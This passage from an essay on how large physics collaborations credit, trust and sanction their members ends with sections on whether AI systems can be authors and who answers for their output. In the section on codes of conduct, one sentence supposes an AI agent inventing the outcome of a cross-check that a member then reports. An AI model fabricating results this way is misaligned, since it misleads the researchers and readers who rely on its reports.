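Members can also learn who did what from internal notes, the detailed write-ups behind each paper. According to ATLAS (2020), these notes set out what each member of the analysis team contributed, and colleagues can use them when writing reference letters. Outsiders normally cannot read them. CMS said it kept its notes private because rivals could use the ideas and everyone would see the mistakes. It also said that if employers started counting notes, the many members who are too busy running the experiment to write any would look less competent than they are.

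ATLAS had a similar worry when it considered letting small groups publish technical papers that use its internal simulation. A reflection group studied the idea for four months in 2019 and 2020 and advised against it, fearing that people would develop tools they could publish quickly and neglect calibration, which is slow and sometimes tedious. This is a good reason for caution, but an outstanding calibrator still has little to show an employer. Boumediene, Gangler and colleagues (2022) report in *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations* that some collaborations let applicants show internal documents to a selection committee. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the committee gets the evidence and the documents stay out of general circulation.

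A convenership is a more visible sign of colleagues' confidence. ATLAS asks the whole collaboration to nominate conveners for its main physics groups, and a search committee appoints them. The physics coordinators choose the subgroup conveners after asking the people concerned for nominations. Members surveyed by the ATLAS board for early-career scientists were reasonably satisfied with the transparency of elections, but less so with posts that individuals fill at their own discretion. In its reply to the European working group on recognition, CMS asked whether members see appointments as fair or as biased "towards the vocal or the well-known".

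Conference talks make members visible to the rest of the field. ATLAS ranks possible speakers by their contributions, nominations from project leaders and others, and the time since their last talk. Members must have done a minimum of technical work in the past three years to be given a talk. Since September 2020 they have also been able to volunteer for particular conferences, and the speakers' committee ranks the volunteers together with its own candidates. The CMS committee considers expertise, past talks, service and who needs the exposure.

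This is a fair way to share out talks, but it makes an invitation harder to interpret. The speaker may be the leading expert on the subject or a competent colleague whose turn had come. The talk may not make clear which, because CMS speakers can show only approved results and an expert must approve what they present. Boumediene and colleagues found that very large collaborations had standardised their talks to control how important results reach the public, which made the talks duller and the speakers less visible.

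### Letters and word of mouth

Employers depend heavily on reference letters to learn what the author list leaves out. ECFA (2020), a summary of the collaborations' replies, mentions letters by very senior people. Employers give weight to a senior physicist's name, but in a collaboration of thousands the writer may never have worked with the applicant. The ATLAS database of members' roles and contributions helps such a writer get the facts right, but it doesn't show whether the applicant admitted mistakes.

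Few colleagues can judge a member's work from experience. *Results of the 2022 ECFA Early-Career Researchers Panel survey on career prospects* (Allen, Augsten and colleagues, 2024) reports that most early-career physicists who belonged to a collaboration worked actively with no more than five of its members in a normal week. Fewer than 30% felt they discussed their career prospects enough with senior researchers other than their supervisor. Boumediene and colleagues therefore want senior scientists to stay active in the working groups, where they can see how younger members perform.

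Because so few people see any one member's work directly, much of what members hear about one another must be second-hand. If five people praise a calibrator but all heard it from the same supervisor, their praise is worth little more than one opinion. An employer or a colleague should ask each of them what they have seen of the calibrator's work.

The CMS career committee advises letter writers and provides information for people outside the collaboration. Other collaborations name a member of the analysis team as a paper's corresponding author, or let their publication board certify who the key contributors were. Boumediene and colleagues also recommend publishing a list of conveners and their responsibilities. ATLAS conceded in 2020 that an outside referee still had trouble understanding what a convener does.

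### What physicists think of the system

The European Committee for Future Accelerators (ECFA), through which physicists in CERN's member countries plan the future of their field, has studied recognition since 1992. After its first survey, of doctoral students at the large colliders of the time, ECFA concluded that their career chances were as good as those of students in smaller experiments, but warned that this might change with the LHC. In 2015 a joint study with the European Physical Society found that particle physicists could evaluate one another well enough, but had difficulty when they competed for jobs with scientists from other fields before panels that did not know how to read their papers.

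ECFA ran a much broader survey in autumn 2018, in which about 1,350 people rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) (ECFA, 2018). More than 80% of them worked on LHC experiments (CERN Courier, *Standing out from the crowd*, 2019), and 44% had permanent posts, well above the true share in the field. Bentvelsen cautioned that the respondents were not necessarily representative (*Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations*, 2018). ECFA published plots of the scores, so the survey shows more clearly which groups were less happy than how many people were unhappy.

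Respondents at every career stage supported alphabetical author lists, which surprised Bentvelsen. They also considered convenerships and conference talks very important signs of a scientist's success, but many had doubts about how collaborations hand them out. Most early-career respondents were neutral or disagreed when asked whether the selection of conveners was transparent and accessible enough. Postdoctoral researchers and junior staff were the least satisfied with the rules for speakers, and ATLAS members were less satisfied than LHCb members. As a result, ATLAS started letting members volunteer for talks.

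Respondents thought that colleagues inside their collaboration recognised their work fairly well, while people outside particle physics had too little information to assess them. In the survey by Allen and colleagues, which 759 early-career physicists answered in 2022 and 2023, respondents were likewise satisfied on average with their visibility within the collaboration and dissatisfied with their visibility outside it. On a five-point scale, they rated the fairness of their group's or collaboration's policies on authorship and on conference speakers at 3.9 each, and the assignment of positions at 3.7. They gave common citation measures, such as the h-index, only 2.5 for how well these reflected their work. (A person with an h-index of 50 has 50 papers with at least 50 citations each.) Such measures barely distinguish between the members of a large experiment, because they have all signed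 the same papers.

In the white paper *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update*, Arling, Burgman and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 804 early-career researchers in Europe to the most recent survey, which closed in January 2025. Of these researchers, 81% felt heard in their local research group, but only 54% in their collaboration. Arling, Burgman and colleagues also complain that young physicists lead important work, from operating experiments to studying future ones, but often get no credit for it when they apply for jobs.

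All these surveys relied on volunteers, and people who had already left the field were unlikely to answer. Still, the results agree well enough to suggest that a physicist's reputation is mostly local, and that it is fairly well informed among close colleagues but much less so among the people who decide on the physicist's next job.

### When a reputation deters careless work

A reputation can make a member more careful because it is something to lose. Suppose a calibrator is tempted to skip a tedious cross-check and report that it went well. Let g be the gain from cutting this corner, q the chance that colleagues find out, and L the value of what the calibrator would then lose, such as good references and the next job. A person who weighs only costs and gains will do the check if

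q × L > g.

Suppose, for illustration, that g = 1 and q = 0.1. A calibrator whose future career is worth L = 20 expects to lose 0.1 × 20 = 2 by skipping the check, which is more than the gain. One with only L = 3 left to lose expects to lose 0.3 and skips it. The expected loss equals the gain at L = g/q = 10.

Other members impose the loss, unlike in the two-person repeated game, for example by choosing somebody else as convener or by writing a lukewarm letter. Knorr-Cetina saw physicists' long shared future as a source of trust. An experiment can last twenty years, most of a working life, and its members often go on to build the next one together. People who expect this have a large L in the inequality. She thought that they regulate their own behaviour, so that collaborations need little supervision.

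Many of the people who do the daily work cannot count on such a future. Among Allen and colleagues' respondents, the most common contracts ran for two to four years, and while 57% explicitly wanted to stay in the field, only 12% thought their chances were pretty good. In the 2025 survey, 89% intended to stay and 45% rated their prospects as okay or pretty good. The 45% figure is higher than the earlier 12% partly because it includes people who called their prospects only okay.

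Let s be the chance of a permanent career if nothing goes wrong, and suppose that being found out would destroy it. If the rest of the current contract is worth 2 and a permanent career is worth 20, then

L = 2 + 20s.

The check is worth the calibrator's effort only if s, the chance of a permanent career, is above 0.4. L is 12 when s is 0.5, so the calibrator does the check, but L falls to 4 when s is 0.1.

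Scarce jobs may also make people more careful, because an employer can choose between two good applicants on the basis of a small blemish. But scarcity makes shortcuts more tempting. ATLAS and CMS both acknowledge that internal review can outlast the contracts of the people who did the analysis, and in some countries a doctoral student must have a paper accepted before graduating. If finishing sooner raises g from 1 to 3, L has to exceed 30 instead of 10.

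People who leave for other work probably have the least to lose. ATLAS noted that employers outside academia sometimes don't ask for references, which makes it harder to get credit for good work. For the same reason, a former member's bad work may never come up. A professor with a permanent post is unlikely to lose it over a careless calibration, but will have to face the same colleagues for decades.

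None of these surveys included a question about cutting corners, so they do not show that members with poor prospects do worse work. Many such members are surely careful because they take pride in the measurement. The inequality shows only how careful self-interest alone would make them.

### Why faults are hard to pin on anyone

The chance of being found out is really several chances multiplied together. Somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to the person responsible, and tell people whose opinion matters to that person. If these have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, then

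q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Complexity lowers the first two probabilities, because small faults fall within the uncertainty and a discrepancy could come from any of several steps. The third depends on people who may prefer to keep quiet, such as a team leader who wants to protect a student.

A collaboration can raise q without hiring more checkers by keeping better records. If these doubled the chance of tracing a fault, from 0.4 to 0.8, q would rise to 0.2 and an L of just over 5 would be enough to deter. ATLAS has improved the author lists of its internal notes and keeps its reconstruction software in a public repository. It did so to give people credit, but a record of who wrote a piece of code also helps colleagues trace faults in the code to that person.

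Complexity has another effect, which the simple inequality leaves out. Careful people make mistakes too, and colleagues may take an honest mistake for negligence. Let r be the chance that someone who did the check properly still loses their reputation. Being careful then has an expected cost of rL, while cutting the corner brings g − qL. Carefulness is the better choice if

(q − r) × L > g.

With L = 20 and q = 0.1, the left side is 1.6 when r is 0.02, so the threat still works. If r rises to 0.06, the left side falls to 0.8 and the threat fails, although colleagues punish careless people as often as before. Judging every error harshly would therefore be a poor way to encourage care. Colleagues need to find out how an error happened before they judge the person who made it.

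The threat can also stop people from admitting mistakes. Suppose the calibrator did the work carefully but later finds an error. Keeping quiet carries an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. If admitting the error would mean losing 3 in standing, a self-interested person says nothing, and everyone goes on using the faulty calibration. A working group that wants to hear about errors should make sure that reporting one does very little harm to a member's standing, and preferably earns some respect.

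### Reputation as evidence of competence

Apart from deterrence, members also use reputations to judge whether somebody can do a job. An expert who retires next month has little left to lose, but thirty years of good calibrations are excellent evidence that the latest one is sound. A new doctoral student may have a whole career at stake but no record to judge. A record can therefore be informative about an AI model even if the model has nothing to lose.

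Reputation is good evidence to the extent that it reflects the quality of the work. Success is an imperfect guide to that quality. ATLAS described cases where two teams develop different ways of doing the same job and the collaboration picks one. The other team may have worked just as well, but its members find it hard to get credit because nothing they made is in use. Other people may have spent months establishing that an idea doesn't work, which saves colleagues from trying it.

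Competence is also quite specific. A convener has shown that they can organise a group and that colleagues wanted them to, which is weak evidence of skill with a calorimeter. An analyst deciding whether to rely on a particular correction learns more from the internal note and from someone who has used the author's earlier corrections than from a list of positions the author has held.

Status can even make bad work more likely, because people check a respected colleague less, as happened with Ninov at Berkeley. Suppose an eminent physicist has 40 to lose if caught cheating. If colleagues check the physicist's work as much as everyone else's, and the probability of detection is q = 0.1, the expected loss from cheating is 4. If they check less because of the physicist's reputation, and q drops to 0.02, the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than a gain of 1. Relying on a good reputation as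 information has then undermined the incentive to be honest. Reviewers can avoid this by choosing what to check according to how much depends on it, regardless of who did the work.

### Who gets believed

Reputations can also mislead because of prejudice, such as the sexist bias Rolin warned about. In *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002), she objects to Hardwig that people's credibility, or how readily others believe them, may not reliably reflect their trustworthiness. She also argues that he neglected how communities help guarantee that scientists' testimony is trustworthy.

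Respondents to the 2018 ECFA survey were asked whether they saw any gender bias in the recognition of individual achievements. Bentvelsen reported a perceived bias, though the answers varied widely. Perceptions alone can't establish how large a bias is. A proper test would compare the appointments and talks of men and women who had done equally good work, which would first require measuring the quality of that work without relying on reputation.

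Bias would also weaken the incentive to be careful. A member who expects colleagues to overlook good work has less to gain from a clean record, so L is smaller. If colleagues are also quicker to blame that member for an honest mistake, r is larger. In the example above, increasing r from 0.02 to 0.06 was enough to make being careful not worthwhile for someone who cared only about gains and losses.

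ATLAS has a diversity group that reports on who gets appointments and conference talks, and the collaboration considers the diversity of the shortlist when it chooses group conveners. It admitted that it pays less attention to this for subgroup conveners, because there are too many to track easily. Individual coordinators make these appointments, which are often a young physicist's first chance to show colleagues that they can lead. A bias at this stage could affect a whole career, since the people who get the first post have more to put in their next application.

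## Sanctions, loss of authorship and expulsion

A bad reputation is an informal penalty that colleagues impose individually. Collaborations can also punish members formally. Because they don't employ most members, they cannot cut anyone's pay and can only take back what they have given, such as a post, access to data, a place on the author list or membership itself.

Losing access to the data harms some members more than others. A doctoral student who loses it halfway through a thesis may have to find a new subject, while a professor may have other projects to turn to.

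### Codes of conduct

LIGO shares a code of conduct with Virgo and KAGRA, its partner collaborations in Europe and Japan. The *Code of Conduct for the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, the Virgo Collaboration* (2026) calls membership "a privilege, not a right" and requires members to comply with the code to remain members. That sentence is fairly new. The 2021 version opened with the aim of keeping workplaces free from discrimination and harassment.

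The 2026 code also forbids scientific misconduct, which it defines in the usual way as fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating equipment, or changing or omitting data so that the record is inaccurate) and plagiarism. LHCb requires its members to follow CERN's code of conduct and work with "the utmost scientific integrity", but attaches no penalty to that clause.

These definitions leave out a good deal of bad work. A calibrator who reports a cross-check that never took place has fabricated a result, but one who reuses an old correction without testing it has probably committed no offence, even though the published Higgs mass may be just as inaccurate. Formal sanctions therefore protect members to some extent from dishonest colleagues but very little from careless ones.

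The codes mostly concern how members treat one another. LUX-ZEPLIN, a dark matter experiment in South Dakota, has unusually detailed rules. Its *LZ Community Agreement* (2023) prohibits falsifying data, but its examples of offences range from speaking rudely to a fellow student to sexual harassment and physical threats. None explicitly involves a falsified result, though one example, a member dismissed by a professional body for severe misconduct, could.

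### From a warning to expulsion

The rules of four experiments give a fair picture of how penalties escalate, although collaborations share no official scale.

| Sanction | Who decides | Grounds | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word or a warning | The team leader at CMS; an ombudsperson or a case review committee at LUX-ZEPLIN | A serious breach of the rules at CMS; at LUX-ZEPLIN, for example, often interrupting a student | Nothing formal, though LUX-ZEPLIN keeps a record |
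| Removal from a post | The collaboration board at LHCb | None specified | The post and its influence |
| Loss of access | The committee at LUX-ZEPLIN, or the spokesperson in urgent cases | For example, bullying a junior colleague | Online channels, meetings or conference talks |
| Loss of authorship | Automatic at LIGO when a group's membership expires | The group has not done its promised work for two review cycles | The right to sign new papers |
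| Expulsion | The Council at LIGO; the institute board at LUX-ZEPLIN | Wilful or egregious violations at LIGO; at LUX-ZEPLIN, for example, sexual harassment | Membership and, at LIGO, any remaining right to sign |

At LHCb, a simple majority of all voting board members can remove a working group's convener, but removing the spokesperson requires two thirds of them, in consultation with CERN's management. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration gives all members free access to detector data, provided that they follow its rules on using the data and publishing results.

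A complaint in LUX-ZEPLIN goes to a five-person case review committee, which the authors elect from among the institutes' representatives. Within 24 hours the chair assigns two members to calm the situation and gather information. These two don't vote, so the other three judge the case. They first decide whether the reported behaviour would break the agreement if it happened as described. If it would, the committee collects more evidence, with advice from a trained staff member at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the three vote on whether a violation occurred. The process should take two to four weeks.

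The committee can issue warnings and temporary suspensions on its own. Expulsion or full suspension requires approval from two thirds of the institute board, where each institute has one vote and institutes with a conflict of interest cannot vote. In urgent cases, the spokesperson can impose sanctions for up to three months without prior approval.

LIGO's route for complaints is slower and goes up through the hierarchy. The first version of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC policy for formal complaints* gave a member 30 days from an incident, or from learning the facts, to write to the head of their group. The head had ten working days to reply. A dissatisfied member could then go to the chairs of the relevant working group, and after that to the spokesperson, who could reject the appeal or refer it to a committee of three.

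The policy did not apply to complaints between members of the same institution. This was a serious gap for research quality, because the person most likely to see a colleague fake a cross-check works in the next office. Such a witness had to rely on the university's own procedures. LIGO has since revised the policy, and the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC Grievance Procedure* is now in its third version.

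An accused member can lose rights before anyone has ruled on the accusation. Under the *Policies and Procedures* of the LISA Consortium, whose scientists are preparing a gravitational-wave observatory in space, a core member accused in a grievance is not in good standing and cannot stand for open posts. This keeps a possible bully from gaining power over the complainant, but it could also tempt someone to file a complaint against a rival just before an election. LUX-ZEPLIN tries to discourage malicious reports by treating them as violations.

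### How membership ends

A LIGO group's membership can expire for non-performance, even without any misconduct. All its members then lose their authorship rights immediately, including those who did their share of the work, so members have good reason to press their colleagues to do theirs. The group can reapply in the usual way.

LIGO can expel a person or a whole group for "willful and/or egregious" violations of its rules. Expulsion requires two thirds of the votes cast in the Council, not counting abstentions. Under draft procedures from the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2023), the spokesperson or the chair of the conduct committee can recommend expulsion, or the proposal can arise from an issue that someone brings to the Council. The accused may submit a written statement before the Council discusses the case and votes.

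The LIGO Scientific Collaboration has since updated its expulsion policy in version 24 of its bylaws, which followed a round of amendments in August 2025. It also updated the clause on the conduct committee, which now has a deputy chair. Freise, Tanner and colleagues (2026) record in *Policies and Procedures of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration* that a new version of the procedures came out in September 2026. The details of an expulsion today may therefore differ from those above.

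Under its 2015 constitution, CMS could expel an institute with two thirds of the votes cast, after a full discussion at a board meeting. At least a third of the eligible institutes had to take part. The smallest share of the board that could expel an institute was therefore

2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9,

or about 22%. On a board of 240 institutes, 80 would have to vote and 54 of them would be enough. LHCb can also end an institute's membership at any time, but it needs two thirds of all voting members, which would be 160 out of 240. A small, determined group of institutes could in theory have expelled another from CMS during a badly attended meeting, while at LHCb a guilty institute might survive because too many representatives stayed at home.

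Individuals take part in CMS at the discretion of their institute, which can withdraw them without a vote. The board steps in only if the team leader fails to settle the matter. The board can also deal with institutes that have stopped communicating. Its chair tries to contact them, then may ask the regional representative and the resources manager to suggest what to do.

Expelling somebody doesn't remove their past work. A group that leaves LIGO must leave its code, results and documents to the collaboration. If the Council expels someone for fabricating tests, and that person wrote a calibration program, other members still have to decide whether they can keep using it. They may need to recheck everything that person worked on, as GSI did with its old decay chains after the element 118 affair, and this could take far more effort than the expulsion.

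### Why expulsions are rarely public

Public cases of a large collaboration expelling a member are very rare. Even Victor Ninov was dismissed by the laboratory that employed him, not by a collaboration. The threat of expulsion may deter nearly all serious offences. But offenders may also leave before a vote, colleagues may be reluctant to expel them, or collaborations may keep the cases confidential.

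An absence of expulsions is poor evidence that members behave well, because the organisation may have no way to expel them. The US National Academy of Sciences, which elects distinguished researchers as members, had no provision for ejecting them until it changed its bylaws in 2019. Hou's *National Academy of Sciences Votes To Change Its Bylaws* reports that 82% of the ballots supported the change, which allows two thirds of the academy's Council to expel a member for proven sexual harassment.

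Quiet departures are likely because LIGO treats people who leave much better than people it expels. Someone who withdraws voluntarily normally stays on the author list for about a year, whereas an expelled member loses that right. LIGO's clauses on termination do not prevent an accused member from withdrawing. Suppose that staying in the collaboration is worth M to such a person, signing papers for another year is worth A, and the disgrace of expulsion costs S. If the chance of expulsion is p, fighting the case is worth (1 − p)M − pS and leaving is worth A. Leaving is therefore the better choice if

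p > (M − A)/(M + S).

With M = 10, A = 1 and S = 5, the accused should leave if the chance of expulsion is above 9/15, or 60%. The strongest cases are therefore the least likely to come to a vote, so the cases that members vote on will often be doubtful.

Reluctance must also play a part. When CMS or LHCb expels an institute, it loses the institute's fees and shift workers, and perhaps the only group that understands some piece of the detector. Representatives also have to vote against people they have worked with for years. Fear of lawsuits is probably a smaller factor in collaborations such as LUX-ZEPLIN, whose members waive any claims against the collaboration that arise from enforcing the agreement or failing to enforce it.

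Confidentiality could hide most of the remaining cases. The LUX-ZEPLIN committee describes a case to the board in abstract terms and reveals the person's identity only after the board has endorsed the sanction. The collaboration as a whole gets anonymous statistics. LIGO's complaints policy provided for closed meetings without recordings. Confidentiality helps protect complainants who may fear retaliation and people who are wrongly accused, but it also means that an outsider might hear nothing about an expulsion even a year later.

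A rough calculation shows how strongly these filters work together. Imagine a collaboration of 6,000 people in which three a year commit an offence that deserves expulsion. Suppose that colleagues notice 30% of the offences, that 30% of those lead to a formal case, that 20% of the cases end in expulsion and that 20% of the expulsions become public. The expected number of public expulsions is

3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0108 a year,

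or about one every 93 years. The percentages are invented, but anything like them would produce the silence we see, with no need for successful deterrence. The threat may still deter some people. A lack of public cases just isn't evidence that it does.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because members who never hear of a sanction may reasonably think the risk is small. Anonymous statistics are a sensible compromise, as they let members see that the committee acts without exposing anyone. They are less useful to other organisations. The LUX-ZEPLIN board considers an applicant's past sanctions elsewhere, and the LISA Consortium bars people from posts if another collaboration or institution has found them in breach of its code. Neither can do this if the previous collaboration has kept the matter secret.

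Hardwig doubted that institutional sanctions were effective enough to replace good character. The rules of these collaborations partly support his doubt, since each step depends on somebody's character. A witness has to speak up, a team leader has to act against their own student, and representatives have to vote against a colleague. But a formal procedure makes each of these steps easier. For example, a student needs less courage to write to an elected committee outside the institute than to complain to their supervisor.

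### OPERA and the neutrinos that seemed too fast

The best-known formal vote against individuals in a physics collaboration did not involve misconduct. OPERA, an experiment in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, detected neutrinos that CERN sent through about 730 kilometres of rock. Light would cover this distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos appeared to arrive some 60 billionths of a second sooner, a difference of one part in 40,000. If the measurement was right, they had travelled faster than light, which relativity forbids.

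Antonio Ereditato, OPERA's spokesperson, announced the result on 22 September 2011, according to Gizmodo's *Two leaders of faster than light neutrino team resign*. Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator, presented it the next day in an internationally broadcast talk. VOA News noted that Ereditato had openly acknowledged that more research was needed and urged other scientists to challenge the findings.

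In February 2012 OPERA disclosed two possible faults in its timing, one in an oscillator that produced the time stamps between GPS synchronisations and the other in the connection of an optical fibre that carried the GPS signal to the experiment's master clock. In a statement reproduced in Science in the net's *Slow Neutrinos?*, the collaboration said the two faults would change the measured travel time in opposite directions. It had not yet worked out how large either effect was.

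Then ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same source and found no sign that they travelled faster than light. Less than two weeks later, OPERA's collaboration board held votes of no confidence in both leaders. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, told Physics World that 55% had voted against Ereditato and that a formal motion needed 67%. This agrees with a report in Science, relayed by Gizmodo, that 16 of the 29 group leaders had voted against the pair. Removing them would have taken 20 votes.

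The motion therefore failed under the rules, but Ereditato resigned on 29 March and Autiero followed a day later. Strassler (2012) reported in *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed?* that OPERA confirmed the timing fault that same week with the help of LVD, another detector in the laboratory. Four experiments, including OPERA, later took new measurements and found that neutrinos travel no faster than light.

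The evidence suggests that colleagues objected to how the two men had handled the result at least as much as to the mistake itself. An unnamed member told Science that many in the collaboration were unhappy with how it was handled. Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* describes months of internal tension and leaks to the media. In *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?*, Commissariat (2012) reports that Autiero felt tensions had always existed in the collaboration and that the publicity had made them worse. If the two men lost their posts for the mistake alone, the vote set a bad example, because it gave others a reason to hide their errors, and Ereditato had gone out of his way to invite criticism.

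The board's vote also distributed responsibility unevenly. Most members of OPERA had signed the paper, and the collaboration had approved its release, yet only the two people at the top faced consequences. Leadership posts exist partly for this purpose, since outsiders need somebody who answers for the whole collaboration. But the vote did little to establish who had failed to check the fibre, which anyone relying on OPERA's next measurement would want to know.

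### The end of Russian membership at CERN

Russian institutes lost their place in the LHC collaborations for a reason unrelated to their physicists' work. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the CERN Council, where the member states' governments are represented, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. That June it said it intended to let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024, and it confirmed this in December 2023. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November.

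The decision affected roughly 500 scientists at Russian institutes. Some of them had already moved to institutes in other countries and could stay in their collaborations. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, so its staff could continue. Ukraine objected to that exception. Two physicists who had done equally good work on the same detector could therefore be treated differently because they had different employers.

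None of this went through the usual procedure for expelling an institute. Institutes from outside CERN's member states need a legal basis for working there, and the Council could remove it without asking the collaborations. LHCb took Russia out of its election regions two days after the Russian agreement expired.

The dispute over author lists began much earlier, in March 2022, when some members of the LHC collaborations, including Ukrainians, did not want to sign papers alongside Russian institutes, several of whose leaders had publicly supported the war. Others answered that the Russian physicists had built and run the detectors for decades, that many of them opposed the invasion, and that removing them would deny them credit for their work. The collaborations could not agree on a list, so for most of a year they kept releasing papers online under the collaboration's name alone and held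 back the final versions from journals.

In early 2023 the collaborations reached a compromise. Papers would name all the individual authors, but a note would replace the name of any Russian or Belarusian institute, stating only that the author's institute had a cooperation agreement with CERN. After the agreements ended, the note described the institute as "formerly covered" by one.

Leaving the employers' names off the paper was a reasonable compromise, because the physicists kept their credit while their employers lost the prestige of appearing on it. However, readers could no longer see from the paper which institute an author came from. The compromise also didn't satisfy everyone, since Ukrainian members still had to share a paper with people paid by the Russian state.

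The case shows why the end of someone's membership shouldn't be treated as evidence about their work. A Russian group's calibration was as good in December 2024 as it had been in November, but the group's members could no longer log in to answer questions about it or correct a fault. The collaborations therefore had to find other people to learn and take over the parts of the detectors and software that the Russian groups had looked after.

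## Whether an AI system can be an author, and who answers for its work

Somebody else has to answer for code an AI system writes, as with the software the Russian groups left behind. Journals do not accept an AI system as an author and hold the human authors responsible for whatever it produces.

### The publishers' rule

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals. According to its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted the text or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for every aspect of the work. AI systems can already do much of the research and drafting, as Moreno and colleagues showed, but they do not meet the accountability requirement. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* excludes them from the author list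 because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity or originality.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, gives the same reason and adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright (COPE, 2023). Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, says in its *Guidance for researchers on use of AI in publishing* that only a human can perform tasks that require accountability.

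AI systems have improved a great deal since COPE published its statement in February 2023, but the rule against listing them as authors has not changed. In January 2026, ICMJE added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations, which tells authors not to list or cite an AI system as an author (ICMJE, 2026).

Authors may still use AI if they disclose it. ICMJE wants the disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper, and warns that journals may treat a failure to disclose as misconduct. COPE wants authors to name the tool and explain how they used it. Springer Nature doesn't require disclosure when AI only improves grammar and style.

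ICMJE reasons that AI tools cannot be responsible and that "therefore" humans are. This doesn't follow by itself, because it is also possible that nobody is responsible, as when a storm floods a detector hall. The human authors are responsible because they agreed to be when they submitted the paper. It is sensible for a journal to require this agreement, but the agreement doesn't ensure that they are able to answer for the work.

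If journals applied them strictly, ICMJE's conditions would exclude most signatories of a CMS paper, as would the criteria that IUPAP's working group proposed. A physicist who has never opened the draft can be listed as an author, but an AI agent that wrote the analysis code cannot. The rule therefore picks out people whom an editor can write to and an employer or a collaboration can penalize, rather than those who know most about the work.

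The main exception to the rule against AI authors is Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 whose papers had AI systems as first authors and could have human co-authors. Such an experiment can show how good the papers are, but the reason for the rule still holds, because a reader who found a mistake would have to raise it with one of the humans.

### Penalties for unchecked AI output

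The preprint server arXiv, where physicists post most of their papers before peer review, has started to enforce human authors' responsibility for their papers. 404 Media reported that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work. He reminded authors that they are responsible for errors, plagiarism and wrong references even if an AI tool produced them.

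Steinn Sigurdsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the output, such as a citation of a paper that does not exist or a leftover note in the model's output to fill in the real numbers. He said that after the year ends, an author may have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before the restrictions are lifted.

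Normally arXiv holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be on the paper. But it would not suspend thousands of people for one bad paper. It would leave the collaboration to find the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main penalty, though arXiv might suspend that member too. Sigurdsson said that members of collaborations had several times posted papers that had not been through internal review.

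The evidence arXiv looks for, such as an invented reference, is crude and easy to recognize. A wrong constant in AI-written calibration code leaves no such trace in the paper, so a collaboration has to rely on its own rules and reviewers for faults of that kind.

### Rules at CERN and in the collaborations

CERN's general principles for AI apply to its personnel and to anyone who uses its computing facilities, including many members of ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. Under them, AI must not displace ultimate human responsibility, users must document how AI contributed to a task, and a human must consistently and critically assess and validate its output. The last requirement goes further than a duty to take the blame, because someone has to check the output. But the principles don't specify how thorough the check must be, so a physicist who only glances at a plot could claim to have validated it.

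*Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026) addresses a German research community that studies the universe and matter, including particle physics. It holds users of software accountable for the results they get from it. It also treats the prompts, configurations and discussions behind an AI system's output as part of the research output, which researchers must archive along with their data. Students may not submit an entirely AI-generated thesis, and they remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their thesis.

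The *Code of Conduct* shared by the gravitational-wave collaborations LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA (revised April 2026) does not mention AI, though its general ban on fabrication still applies to members who use AI. If an AI agent invents the outcome of a cross-check and a member reports it in good faith, the member did not make up the result, and the agent is not a member. A committee could reasonably call this carelessness rather than fabrication, and formal sanctions deal least well with carelessness. A rule that members must verify AI output before they report it would close this gap, since a member who skipped the check would have broken the rule even if they believed the result.

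### Koskinen's argument that nobody can answer for opaque AI

All these rules assume that a human can take responsibility for an AI system's work. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives a reason to doubt it. Her argument has four premises:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, so they have to trust them, in the moral sense in which a failure can be a betrayal.
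2. It makes sense to trust someone in this way only if they can take responsibility for what they do.
3. AI systems cannot take responsibility.
4. Many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, so no human can take full, informed responsibility for how they work.

If all four are true, a scientist who uses the output of such a system depends on something that nobody trustworthy stands behind.

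Premise 4 distinguishes AI from other equipment. A readout chip cannot take responsibility either, but a physicist who does not understand it can trust the engineer who designed it. Koskinen takes her account of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about the process that bears on whether its results are right. The physicist could learn how the chip works, but the computations in a large neural network are too fast and complex for any human to follow, so no engineer fully understands them.

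Koskinen's example is a small, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. When they put it in a picture, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. It was not entirely clear why the trick worked. Koskinen writes that a scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but might not notice an equally serious mistake that was less absurd.

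Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single agent, with the human part responsible for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that people and their instruments can form such an agent, but only if the person can respond when something goes wrong, which may not be possible with an opaque system. Andy Clark sets a weaker condition, pointing out that people rely on their own memories without monitoring how memory works. Koskinen answers that science does not accept a private memory as a justification. Researchers have to give reasons that others can examine, and they may have none for the output of an opaque system.

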